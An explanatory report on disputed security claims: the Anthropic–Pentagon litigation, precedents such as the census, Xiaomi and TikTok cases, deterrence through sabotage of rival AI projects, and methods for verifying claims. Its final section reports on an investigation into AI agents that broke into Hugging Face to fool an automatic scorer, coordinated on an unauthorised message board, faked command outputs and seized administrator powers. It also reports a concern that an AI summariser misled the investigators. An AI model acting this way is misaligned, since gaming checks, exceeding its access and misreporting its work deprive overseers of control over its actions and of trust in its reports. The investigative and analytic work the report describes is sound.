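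A commander can't stop mid-raid to argue about terms of service. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to uncertainty about those terms.

The two incidents are less alarming in Lin's account. The refusals she described affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. As for the operation, Amodei had told the Pentagon before it imposed the label that he did not object to that use. Even if the worry was sound, it was a good reason to switch suppliers, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do and Anthropic had offered to help with.

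Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao did consider the government's motive when they addressed Anthropic's free speech claim, and they reached the opposite conclusion from Lin.

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Why officials acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising them in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| The Pentagon's continued dealings with Anthropic | Officials did not really fear sabotage. | Officials were not punishing its views on AI safety. |
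| Skipped procedures | They might have changed the decision. | They would have made no difference. |
| Milder measures | Nothing suggests that Hegseth considered any. | He could reasonably choose a "clean break". |
| Anthropic's chance to respond | It should have come before the label. | It could come afterwards. |

The two courts could both be partly right about the continued dealings. If the Pentagon mainly wanted its contract term, it would have kept negotiating and used the label as pressure. The government could reply that it did fear Anthropic and that a signed contract would have removed the danger. But its lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, which a signature would not have prevented. There is therefore strong evidence that fear of sabotage did not motivate the Pentagon. It is less clear whether officials wanted to punish criticism,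 win a negotiation or avoid depending on a supplier that might say no.

The majority's view of the skipped procedures also deserves some suspicion. The missing hearing may have been legally harmless if nothing Anthropic said could have changed Hegseth's mind, but a missing hearing is also what we would expect if he had already decided.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defense secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

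According to National Law Review (2026), the ruling could mean that a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay counts as a supply chain risk, because it could deny the government access. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

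The judges' politics explain only part of the split. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, but George H.W. Bush, a Republican, appointed Henderson.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed this on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. By 20 November the full court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably take the case, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak support for that forecast unless we also know how many such requests the court refused.

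### The census and Xiaomi

Lin borrowed her test for pretext from a case about the census, not national security. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the next census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question from his first days in office. His staff had looked for a department to request it, and the Justice Department made the request only after others had declined and Ross had spoken to the attorney general.

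In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had given a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, namely that it would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that Ross could lawfully have added the question and that officials may have unstated reasons for a decision. But he found too great a mismatch between this decision and the explanation for it. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy would now look for evidence of bad faith.

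A court can also reject a security claim without deciding whether officials were sincere. In January 2021, in the last week of Trump's first term, the Pentagon labelled the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon's two reasons were that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and artificial intelligence and that its founder had received a Chinese state award for his contribution to socialism.

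Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the Pentagon's label on Xiaomi that March. He noted that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, and that 5G and AI were becoming common in consumer electronics. Such evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because we would expect to find it for almost any large Chinese technology company, military or not. Contreras also doubted that the label was vital to national security, because the Pentagon had not used its power to impose it for almost two decades. In May the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from its list.

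The four signs that Lin relied on appear in these earlier cases too, though not all in either one.

| Sign | Census question | Xiaomi | Anthropic, in Lin's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from the time | Ross wanted the question before he had the reason. | The file contained little evidence of military ties. | Michael wrote his memo after the announcement. |
| Departures from procedure | Ross's staff solicited the request they later cited. | Not central | The wrong official assessed the risk. |
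| Poor fit between reason and action | The Census Bureau thought existing records would give better data. | The facts applied to many civilian firms. | The ban covered work unrelated to defence. |
| Inconsistent treatment | Not central | The Pentagon had hardly used the power before. | Other AI models carried the same technical risk. |

### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The government argued that China might collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users and might secretly manipulate what they saw. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law based on the data collection concern alone.

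TikTok argued that Congress had acted because of the second ground, which is harder to reconcile with free speech. The justices answered that Congress would have passed the law to protect the data anyway. They were reluctant to examine Congress's motives at all, especially when both parties had voted for the law. Lin asked a similar question about whether the Pentagon would have acted against Anthropic without the company's public criticism. But once Anthropic had shown that its criticism was a substantial motive, she made the government prove that it would have done the same anyway.

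The justices also deferred to the government's prediction of what China might do, and did not require proof that China had already taken Americans' data through TikTok. They let the law single out TikTok even though other apps collect similar data, because Congress may deal with one part of a problem at a time. Inconsistent treatment therefore counts for less against a legislature than against an agency. This is somewhat reasonable, because hundreds of legislators may vote for a law for different reasons, and Congress, unlike an agency, doesn't have to explain itself.

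After the ruling, President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law. This suggests that he didn't consider the danger urgent, but it is poor evidence of why Congress had passed the law nine months earlier under another president.

### The World Trade Organization

Governments can also challenge one another's security claims at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its rules let a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia invoked this exception and argued that no panel could review its claim.

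The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed, and divided the matter into parts:

- Whether an emergency exists is a question of fact for the panel.
- A member decides for itself what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and can't relabel a trade interest as a security one.
- The measure must be at least plausible as a way to protect those interests.

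The panel ruled for Russia because Russia's armed conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and restricting goods that crossed their border was a believable response. It didn't try to find out whether Russia also wanted to punish Ukraine for its trade agreement with the European Union. A panel using this test can therefore reject a reason that makes no sense, but not a believable reason that hides another one.

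Some measures do fail the test. In 2020 another panel examined measures Saudi Arabia took during its break with Qatar. It accepted that keeping Saudi lawyers from working for a Qatari broadcaster could be a way of cutting off contact. But it saw no security purpose in Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a television service that pirated the broadcaster's programmes.

The United States has long maintained that each country is the only judge of its own security. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the steel and aluminium tariffs that Trump had imposed in 2018 on national security grounds, because they found no emergency in international relations. The Biden administration refused to remove the tariffs and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which couldn't hear the case because the United States had been blocking the appointment of its judges for years. Also in December 2022, China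 filed a complaint about American limits on chip exports, and the United States again replied that the WTO was not the right place to settle national security questions.

American officials reasonably object to outside review, since a government may be unable to explain a real threat to a panel without revealing how it learned of the threat. But a country that is the only judge of its own good faith can use the national security exception as a pretext whenever it likes.

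### Secrecy, deference and delay

Secret evidence causes the same difficulty in American courts. In the TikTok case, the government submitted classified material that the company's lawyers couldn't see. The Supreme Court did not rely on it, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he was glad it hadn't. Secrecy is a poor excuse in the Anthropic case because the government put its entire record on Lin's public docket.

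Judicial deference makes a government's victory in court less informative about its motives than its defeat. Suppose 30 of 100 security measures are pretexts, and a cautious court strikes down 9 of the pretexts and only 1 of the 70 honest measures. A measure the court strikes down is then 90 per cent likely to be a pretext, while one it upholds is still 23 per cent likely to be one (21 of 90), not much below the initial 30 per cent. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is therefore fairly weak evidence that the Pentagon was sincere. Lin's ruling is stronger evidence that it was not, but it would be stronger still if the D.C. Circuit judges had agreed with her about the motive.

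Even a company that wins in court may gain little. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have let the Chinese firm Hesai respond to the unclassified evidence before listing it as a "Chinese military company". The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the listing in place, according to Lin's August order.

Delay usually helps the government. In April the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that Anthropic's case raised "novel and difficult questions", but it declined to suspend the label while it considered them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war. By the time it ruled, the Pentagon's original 180-day deadline for removing Claude from its systems had passed.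 In the census case, delay hurt the government because the Trump administration ran out of time to find a new reason before it had to print the forms.

A short restriction may end before a judge can stop it. Even acting quickly, Judge Lin took 17 days after Anthropic sued to issue her first injunction, and she gave the government another week to appeal before it took effect. The Commerce Department's June directive against two Anthropic models lasted 18 days.

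## Could evidence about a rival's AI project justify sabotage or attack?

Some strategists expect governments to threaten one another's AI projects, and perhaps attack them, because of secret evidence about what those projects will soon be able to do. Unlike a ban, which a court can overturn months later, a missile strike on a data centre cannot be undone.

The best-known plan of this kind is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI. They called their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

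### How the threat is supposed to work

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if only one state had it, that state might invent weapons nobody could resist, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage a superintelligence project before it succeeded. If every state expected this, none would try to dominate the others.

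States would watch one another's chips, computing power and data centres, find out what leading scientists were working on, and spy on laboratories. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. The authors think this could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one. A project would be at risk if even one rival found it unacceptable.

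That rival would then climb an escalation ladder:

- spying on the project;
- covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run;
- open cyberattacks;
- physical strikes on data centres or their power supplies;
- wider hostilities.

Under the plan, states would explain beforehand which conduct would provoke which response. They would also build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may become the default even if nobody adopts the plan.

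Under this proposal, a state would act on a forecast, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that has already begun. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare their idea to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That comparison is not reassuring, because President Trump's claims went beyond what his own agencies had found even though inspectors had measured Iran's uranium for years.

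### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that their size and heat would make it difficult for a state to put them underground. But a satellite picture of a data centre shows little about what the AI systems developed there can do.

| What outsiders want to know | Nuclear programme | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site exist? | Satellites can find many reactors and enrichment plants. | Satellites can find large data centres. |
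| What can it produce? | Inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has and how highly enriched it is. | Only someone with access to an unreleased model can test it. |
| What is it for? | The buildings and materials give clues. | The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model. |
| How close is it to the danger? | Analysts can estimate how long it would take to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. | There is no agreed measure, and a better algorithm can speed up progress without any new building. |
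| What else would an inspection reveal? | Little about the country's other military forces | Algorithms, training data and possibly military secrets |

Nuclear evidence can be ambiguous too. At Al-Kibar, American analysts recognised a reactor but had low confidence that it was for weapons. With AI, outsiders often can't even tell what a project can do. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that states accepted nuclear inspections partly because nuclear work is a narrow field, so inspectors at a power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Checking an AI model thoroughly could expose commercial and military secrets, so Vaynman and Volpe think an AI version of the nuclear inspectorate is unworkable for the most general models.

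Jason Ross Arnold makes a related criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. Officials could also underestimate a rival by judging it on its infrastructure. DeepSeek developed R1, released in January 2025, with much less infrastructure than leading American models needed, and senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

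An intelligence recursion would be harder still to spot from outside. A data centre could look the same from above whether AI systems were doing half of the research or all of it. Even the developer might not be sure when a recursion had begun. Amodei's claim that AI was already speeding up AI research, for instance, could be true even if people were still directing nearly all of it.

Spies could learn much more than satellites can show. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", and a spy who could read a company's internal messages might learn whether people or AI systems were designing its next model. This is their best answer to Arnold. But such spying depends on companies continuing to neglect their security, and Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones, although leading Chinese firms also publish many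 of their models. A spy who can check a model's progress may also be able to steal it, which gives the target good reason to keep spies out.

Public statements are easier to collect but less reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how AI-led research could accelerate progress, and argue that states can't base their security on the hope that such companies are wrong. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, warns in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate what AI will do, because doing so attracts investment. A rival government could therefore use a boast meant for investors to justify sabotage. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had a similar effect in the 1950s.

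### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a country's intelligence agencies examine 200 suspected projects, of which 10 (5 per cent) are near the threshold. Their warning system catches 90 per cent of those, so it gives 9 real alarms and misses one project. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 190, which adds 19 false alarms. Only 9 of the 28 alarms, about a third, are real.

With these error rates, an alarm would be 90 per cent likely to be right only if half of all the suspected projects were near the threshold. An official who hears that the system is "90 per cent accurate" may assume that an alarm is always that likely to be right.

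| Share of suspected projects near the threshold | Share of alarms that are real, if the system wrongly flags 10% of the others | The same, if it wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row describes AI, because there are no known past cases of superintelligence to count. An official who already believes that a rival is racing for dominance will choose a lower row and find the alarm convincing, while a colleague who has seen the same intelligence can reasonably dismiss it.

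Allowing any single rival to act would make matters worse. If three countries each ran a system with the original error rates, and their mistakes were unrelated, 27 per cent of the harmless projects would be wrongly flagged by at least one of them. Only 16 per cent of all flagged projects would then be dangerous.

A second check helps a great deal if it uses different evidence. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 8 of the 9 real alarms and about 2 of the 19 false ones. Of the projects flagged by both checks, 81 per cent would then be near the threshold. If both checks relied on the same informant, like Curveball in the Iraq case, most of that benefit would disappear.

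A one-in-three chance of danger can still justify action if the danger is great enough. A state that struck after all 28 alarms would prevent at most 9 disasters, so the policy would be worthwhile if each disaster was more than about three times as bad as a strike. Someone who expects a disaster to destroy their country will think almost any alarm justifies a strike. But a strike on a nuclear-armed rival could also end in catastrophe, so a fair comparison has to include the worst case on both sides. Milder responses, such as more spying or a demand for an explanation, are easier to justify because they do little harm when the alarm is false.

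Researchers also disagree about how bad the disaster would be. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. James Fearon, the political scientist who analysed costly signals, doubts this in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He thinks even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a state confident that it could destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal in one strike. Its opponent could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably or cut its control systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop someone smuggling a bomb into a port. If Fearon is right, a state that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion, so it would have less reason to risk a war to avoid falling behind. His argument doesn't address the other fear, that the developer might lose control of its own system.

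### The critics and the authors' replies

Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, published an early critique in March 2025. One of its main points, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI development is fragile, since it depends on a few very large sites and on chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. The critique is describing the destruction of a country's AI industry, while Hendrycks and Khoja are describing the delay of one project. Delay is much easier, but it may only postpone the danger.

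Cyberattacks may also become less effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that advanced projects could use large numbers of AI systems to fix their own software flaws. If that made the projects resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals would lose their milder options and could threaten them only with missiles.

Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that abandons its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would have lost to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push a determined state towards safer methods and force it to spend money on defences. They add that if the state protected its project and refused to negotiate, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

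That last inference is unreliable. A laboratory that planned to dominate the world would protect its data centres, but so would one worried about thieves. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect its weights, and Mazarr recommends hardening and dispersing AI facilities as a way to prevent war. Since the people running nearly any valuable project have reasons to protect it, protection is weak evidence of aggression. Refusing all talks is somewhat better evidence, though innocent governments sometimes refuse them too.

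Another difficulty is that rivals might not have time to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years by most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold if necessary. An earlier threshold would give states more time, but it would also apply to more projects that would never have become dangerous.

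In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any country could get far enough ahead to dominate, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could quickly open a decisive gap. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, which would leave no obvious moment to attack. If he is right, an alarm about a sudden leap is less likely to be true, and a state loses less by waiting for more evidence.

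RAND's most serious objection is that the plan could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Arnold describes how this could lead to war, with each government tempted to attack first because it fears the other will attack if a breakthrough seems close. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence itself creates these dangers, and that agreed steps and better communication would reduce them. They are partly right, because governments would misread each other's AI projects even if nobody had thought of mutual sabotage. But a false alarm is much more dangerous when a government has announced that it will act on alarms.

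Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both improve their intelligence gathering and make their societies more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and would not try to slow AI down. Either country could make a promise not to attack insincerely, while defences work whether or not the other side is telling the truth. However, being able to survive an attack by someone else's AI is little help if the AI escapes everyone's control, which is a weakness of both proposals.

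### Cover for an attack on a competitor

A government whose AI companies are losing customers to a foreign laboratory could announce that secret intelligence shows the laboratory making a "bid for dominance", then have its hackers wreck the laboratory's main training run a month before the laboratory releases a cheaper model. Outsiders couldn't infer the government's motive from its choice of target, because the most commercially successful laboratory is often also the one closest to superintelligence. The attack might also destroy the records that could have shown whether the accusation was true.

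Covert sabotage is even harder to judge because the attacker doesn't have to give a reason. Hendrycks and Khoja say their scheme works whether or not anyone can trace the sabotage, since developers would still fear losing their projects. But they also want early sabotage to signal that a rival has crossed a line. A laboratory whose training run fails for no clear reason can't tell whether the cause was a safety warning, a competitor's attack or its own mistake.

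Hendrycks and Khoja also write that seeking dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that threatening to sabotage such a project is self-defence. The RAND critics had called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Self-defence is a fair description if a state really is seeking total power. But Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, so a hostile government could claim self-defence against much of a rival's industry. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually isn't, and a model still in training is hardly an imminent attack, however capable its successors might become.

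The state leading the AI race may be the one most tempted to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that war over artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks, is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. A leader that attacked a weaker competitor would have trouble claiming that the competitor was about to dominate the world. It could more plausibly claim that the competitor was careless and might lose control of its AI.

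The second reason, fear of losing control of self-improving AI, is easier to test because it should apply at home too. A government that sincerely had this fear would stop its own laboratories from doing the work for which it attacked a foreign one. If it feared only foreign domination, it might let them continue. A government that cites loss of control while its own companies do the same work is probably hiding its main reason.

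### Would declared thresholds help?

Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity. They point out that American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and that no rival has tested the limit. They also note that laws rely on vague words such as "reasonable". But everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas few people could tell whether a laboratory had started an intelligence recursion. Courts also interpret vague laws, while in a case of AI sabotage the accusing government would decide what its own words meant.

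A declared threshold would make some pretexts harder to use. If a state had announced that it would act only against fully autonomous AI research, it would have to explain an attack on a laboratory where people still directed the work. Mueller warns that a rival could also use a clear line to judge how close it can safely go. A laboratory could, for instance, try to stay below the threshold by keeping one engineer to approve every decision its AI made. He adds that leaders dislike rigid commitments, and that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out their threats over the past decade.

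A dishonest accuser could also exploit a precise threshold, because it would know exactly what to allege. This matters most when the threshold depends on something outsiders can't see. Suppose AI may do no more than 80 per cent of a laboratory's research. A hostile government could claim that secret sources put the figure at 85 per cent, and nobody outside the laboratory could prove otherwise. A limit on a data centre's electricity supply would be much easier to check, but it would also cover harmless services with many customers and might miss an efficient project like DeepSeek's. A state could also set the limit just above the size of its own data centres.

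Declared thresholds would therefore make pretexts harder to use only if outsiders could check whether a project had crossed them and the states that declared them also obeyed them. Even then, there would still be false alarms, so a crossed threshold would be a better reason to demand access to a project than to bomb it.

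## Which procedures let outsiders check a claim without trusting the speaker?

Access to an AI project or an intelligence file is of little use if the people who grant it also decide what outsiders see. Outsiders need procedures that would expose a mistake or a lie even when the speaker wants to hide it. Some of these procedures govern how government analysts write up their evidence. Others let people outside an AI company repeat its tests or read its records.

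### Standards for intelligence analysts

The American intelligence agencies adopted common standards for their analysts in 2007. The director of national intelligence last reapproved them in June 2023, according to the agencies' web page *IC Analytic Standards*. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), contains the standards and requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and explain any change from earlier reports. Where they can, analysts should also say what new information would change their minds.

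The directive gives fixed meanings to words of probability. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Anyone who can see the reports can then check how often the predicted events happen. If an agency calls 100 events likely and only 30 happen, it has been exaggerating. This check catches habitual exaggeration but can't settle a single disputed claim, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Fixed meanings would also improve AI companies' announcements. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a danger might think the chance is 2 per cent or 70 per cent, whereas an analyst following the directive would have to say which.

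Confidence is different from probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance, while someone who has never seen the coin might give the same odds with low confidence. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Analysts must also bring significant disagreements between agencies to policymakers' attention, which helps prevent a false impression of unanimity. But the directive covers what analysts write for officials, not what officials tell the public. Senior officials received the dissents over Iraq's aluminium tubes but mostly left them out of their speeches. In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard similarly left the agencies' finding about Iranian enrichment out of her spoken testimony. The directive doesn't bind CAISI or AI companies either,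 though they could easily adopt its vocabulary.

An analyst who feels pressure to change a finding can complain in confidence to an ombuds, an official who holds no other post in the intelligence director's office. Analysts in other agencies must usually try their own agency's procedures first. The ombuds reports to one of the director's deputies, so a complaint about pressure from the top may reach people close to those applying it. Outsiders would probably hear of the complaint only through Congress or a leak.

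### Comparing rival explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised a method for weighing alternative explanations called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, instead of looking for support for her favourite.

Suppose a ministry bans a foreign AI model, saying that the model lets beginners break into hospital networks. The numbers below are an analyst's estimates of how likely each piece of evidence would be under each of three explanations.

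| Evidence | The model adds real danger | A faulty test misled officials | Officials wanted to protect a domestic firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry calls the model dangerous. | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The ministry keeps its test secret. | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The developer denies the charge. | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Outsiders find that older models give the same help. | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| In an email from before the test, an official asks staff to find grounds for a ban. | 5% | 5% | 30% |

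Three of the facts fit real danger very well, but they fit the other two explanations equally well. An analyst who read only the column about real danger would miss this. If she began by thinking the three explanations equally likely, these facts should not change her view. The finding about older models lowers the chance of real danger from 33 per cent to 8 per cent and raises the others to 46 per cent each. The email then makes pretext more likely than error. Multiplying the numbers in each column and scaling the results to add up to 100 gives an 84 per cent chance that officials were protecting a domestic firm, a 14 per cent chance that a faulty test misled them, and a 2 per cent chance that the danger was real.

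Heuer's version marks evidence as consistent or inconsistent, but the reasoning is similar. The method catches analysts who collect support for one theory without asking whether the same facts support its rivals. It doesn't stop a biased analyst from choosing biased numbers, and it can't select an explanation that nobody listed. For example, the table omits the possibility that the model was dangerous but officials banned it for commercial reasons, which would fit the email just as well. The method may not improve accuracy, either. When the psychologist David Mandel and two colleagues tested it with working intelligence analysts, those who used it judged probabilities slightly less accurately than those who didn't.

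The stronger argument for the method is that it helps critics. If a ministry published its table, critics could point to the number they thought was wrong.

### Repeating the test

A second laboratory that repeats a test can catch invented results, chance results and many honest mistakes. UK AISI and CAISI both measured the hacking ability of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and found that it lagged behind American models by almost the same amount. Neither needed permission, because Z.ai had published the weights. For a closed model, testers need the developer's consent, and a developer is most likely to refuse when it expects a bad result.

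Replication also repeats any flaw in the test's design. If two institutes repeated Amazon's test of Fable 5 exactly, both would confirm that the jailbreak worked, but neither would learn whether it added any danger. A better second test would change one thing, such as the model or the difficulty of the task.

Testers should also decide beforehand what result would count as dangerous. A ministry that sees a score of 62 and then announces that anything above 60 is dangerous could have chosen the threshold to fit the score. If it had committed to 70 before the test, it would have to admit that the model fell short. A threshold fixed in advance exposes this kind of adjustment, but it doesn't help when the test measures the wrong thing, as the expert-quality rating seems to have done in Amazon's weapons-planning exercise. A developer can also rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did in February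 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

### Confirming a result without publishing it

A government with good reason not to publish a working cyberattack or a recipe for a toxin can still prove later that it hasn't altered its evidence. A standard computer program can turn any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Nobody can reconstruct a detailed report from its hash, but changing even one comma in the report produces a different hash. If the government published the hash of its test plan before the test and the hash of its results afterwards, a later inquiry could confirm that neither document had changed since its hash was published.

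Outsiders can use a published hash to detect whether a document was backdated or rewritten, but not whether the original was honest. A ministry could also publish the hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true. Outsiders therefore need to know how many documents the ministry registered, as well as the contents of the one it reveals.

Outsiders can check hacking claims more directly. A sceptic can put a secret string, known as a flag, on a protected computer and challenge the developer's model to retrieve it. If the developer returns the right string, the sceptic has good evidence that the model broke in, and nobody has to publish the method. But there must be no other way to work out the string. In the July 2026 test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents worked out within hours how the test generated its flags, so they could produce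 correct ones without completing the attacks. A random string that only the sceptic knew would have prevented this.

When evidence can't be turned into a puzzle of this sort, the practical alternative is to let a few people read it in confidence, provided the speaker doesn't choose them all. Hugh Gaitskell's acceptance of the Cuban photographs was useful evidence because he had suspected a trick. Anthropic picked the one outside expert known to have read Amazon's paper on Fable 5. Her account would have persuaded more people if the Commerce Department had named a second reader.

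### Six days at OpenAI

An outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives a good idea of what visitors to an AI company can learn. OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days there over three visits. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, published a summary of the same investigation under the same title.

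The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this left gaps, and OpenAI eventually gave them a larger set of 1,196, found with a simple search for agents that used an unauthorised message board. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. That check would expose a company that had held back many transcripts, unless it had also deleted the matching messages.

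The investigators confirmed that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Many of the agents, however, already believed their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for solutions.

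| Subject | What the investigators had | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' actions | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | Most had gaps, and at least 96 contained command outputs that agents had faked. |
| The agents' messages | A copy of the main message board | OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator powers that might have let them alter it. |
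| The main model involved | Records of its past behaviour | OpenAI had encrypted the model and restricted access to it, so they couldn't run new tests. |
| Other incidents | Almost nothing from before 7 July | OpenAI set the dates at 26 June to 13 July, though it said agents had used such boards since May. |

The team also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intruders got, or whether the company's repairs were adequate. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but it gives hardly any evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

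Nearly all of the material came through OpenAI, which assured the team that the transcripts were unredacted. Records from the victim, Hugging Face, provided a partial check. Hugging Face reported that it had cut the intruders off on 13 July, and the transcripts were consistent with that.

The investigators couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model had made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. The model made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time, and it summarised one agent's act without making clear that the act was malicious or deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators on purpose. An open-weight model from another developer could have rechecked a sample on OpenAI's computers, so that no transcripts went to a competitor.

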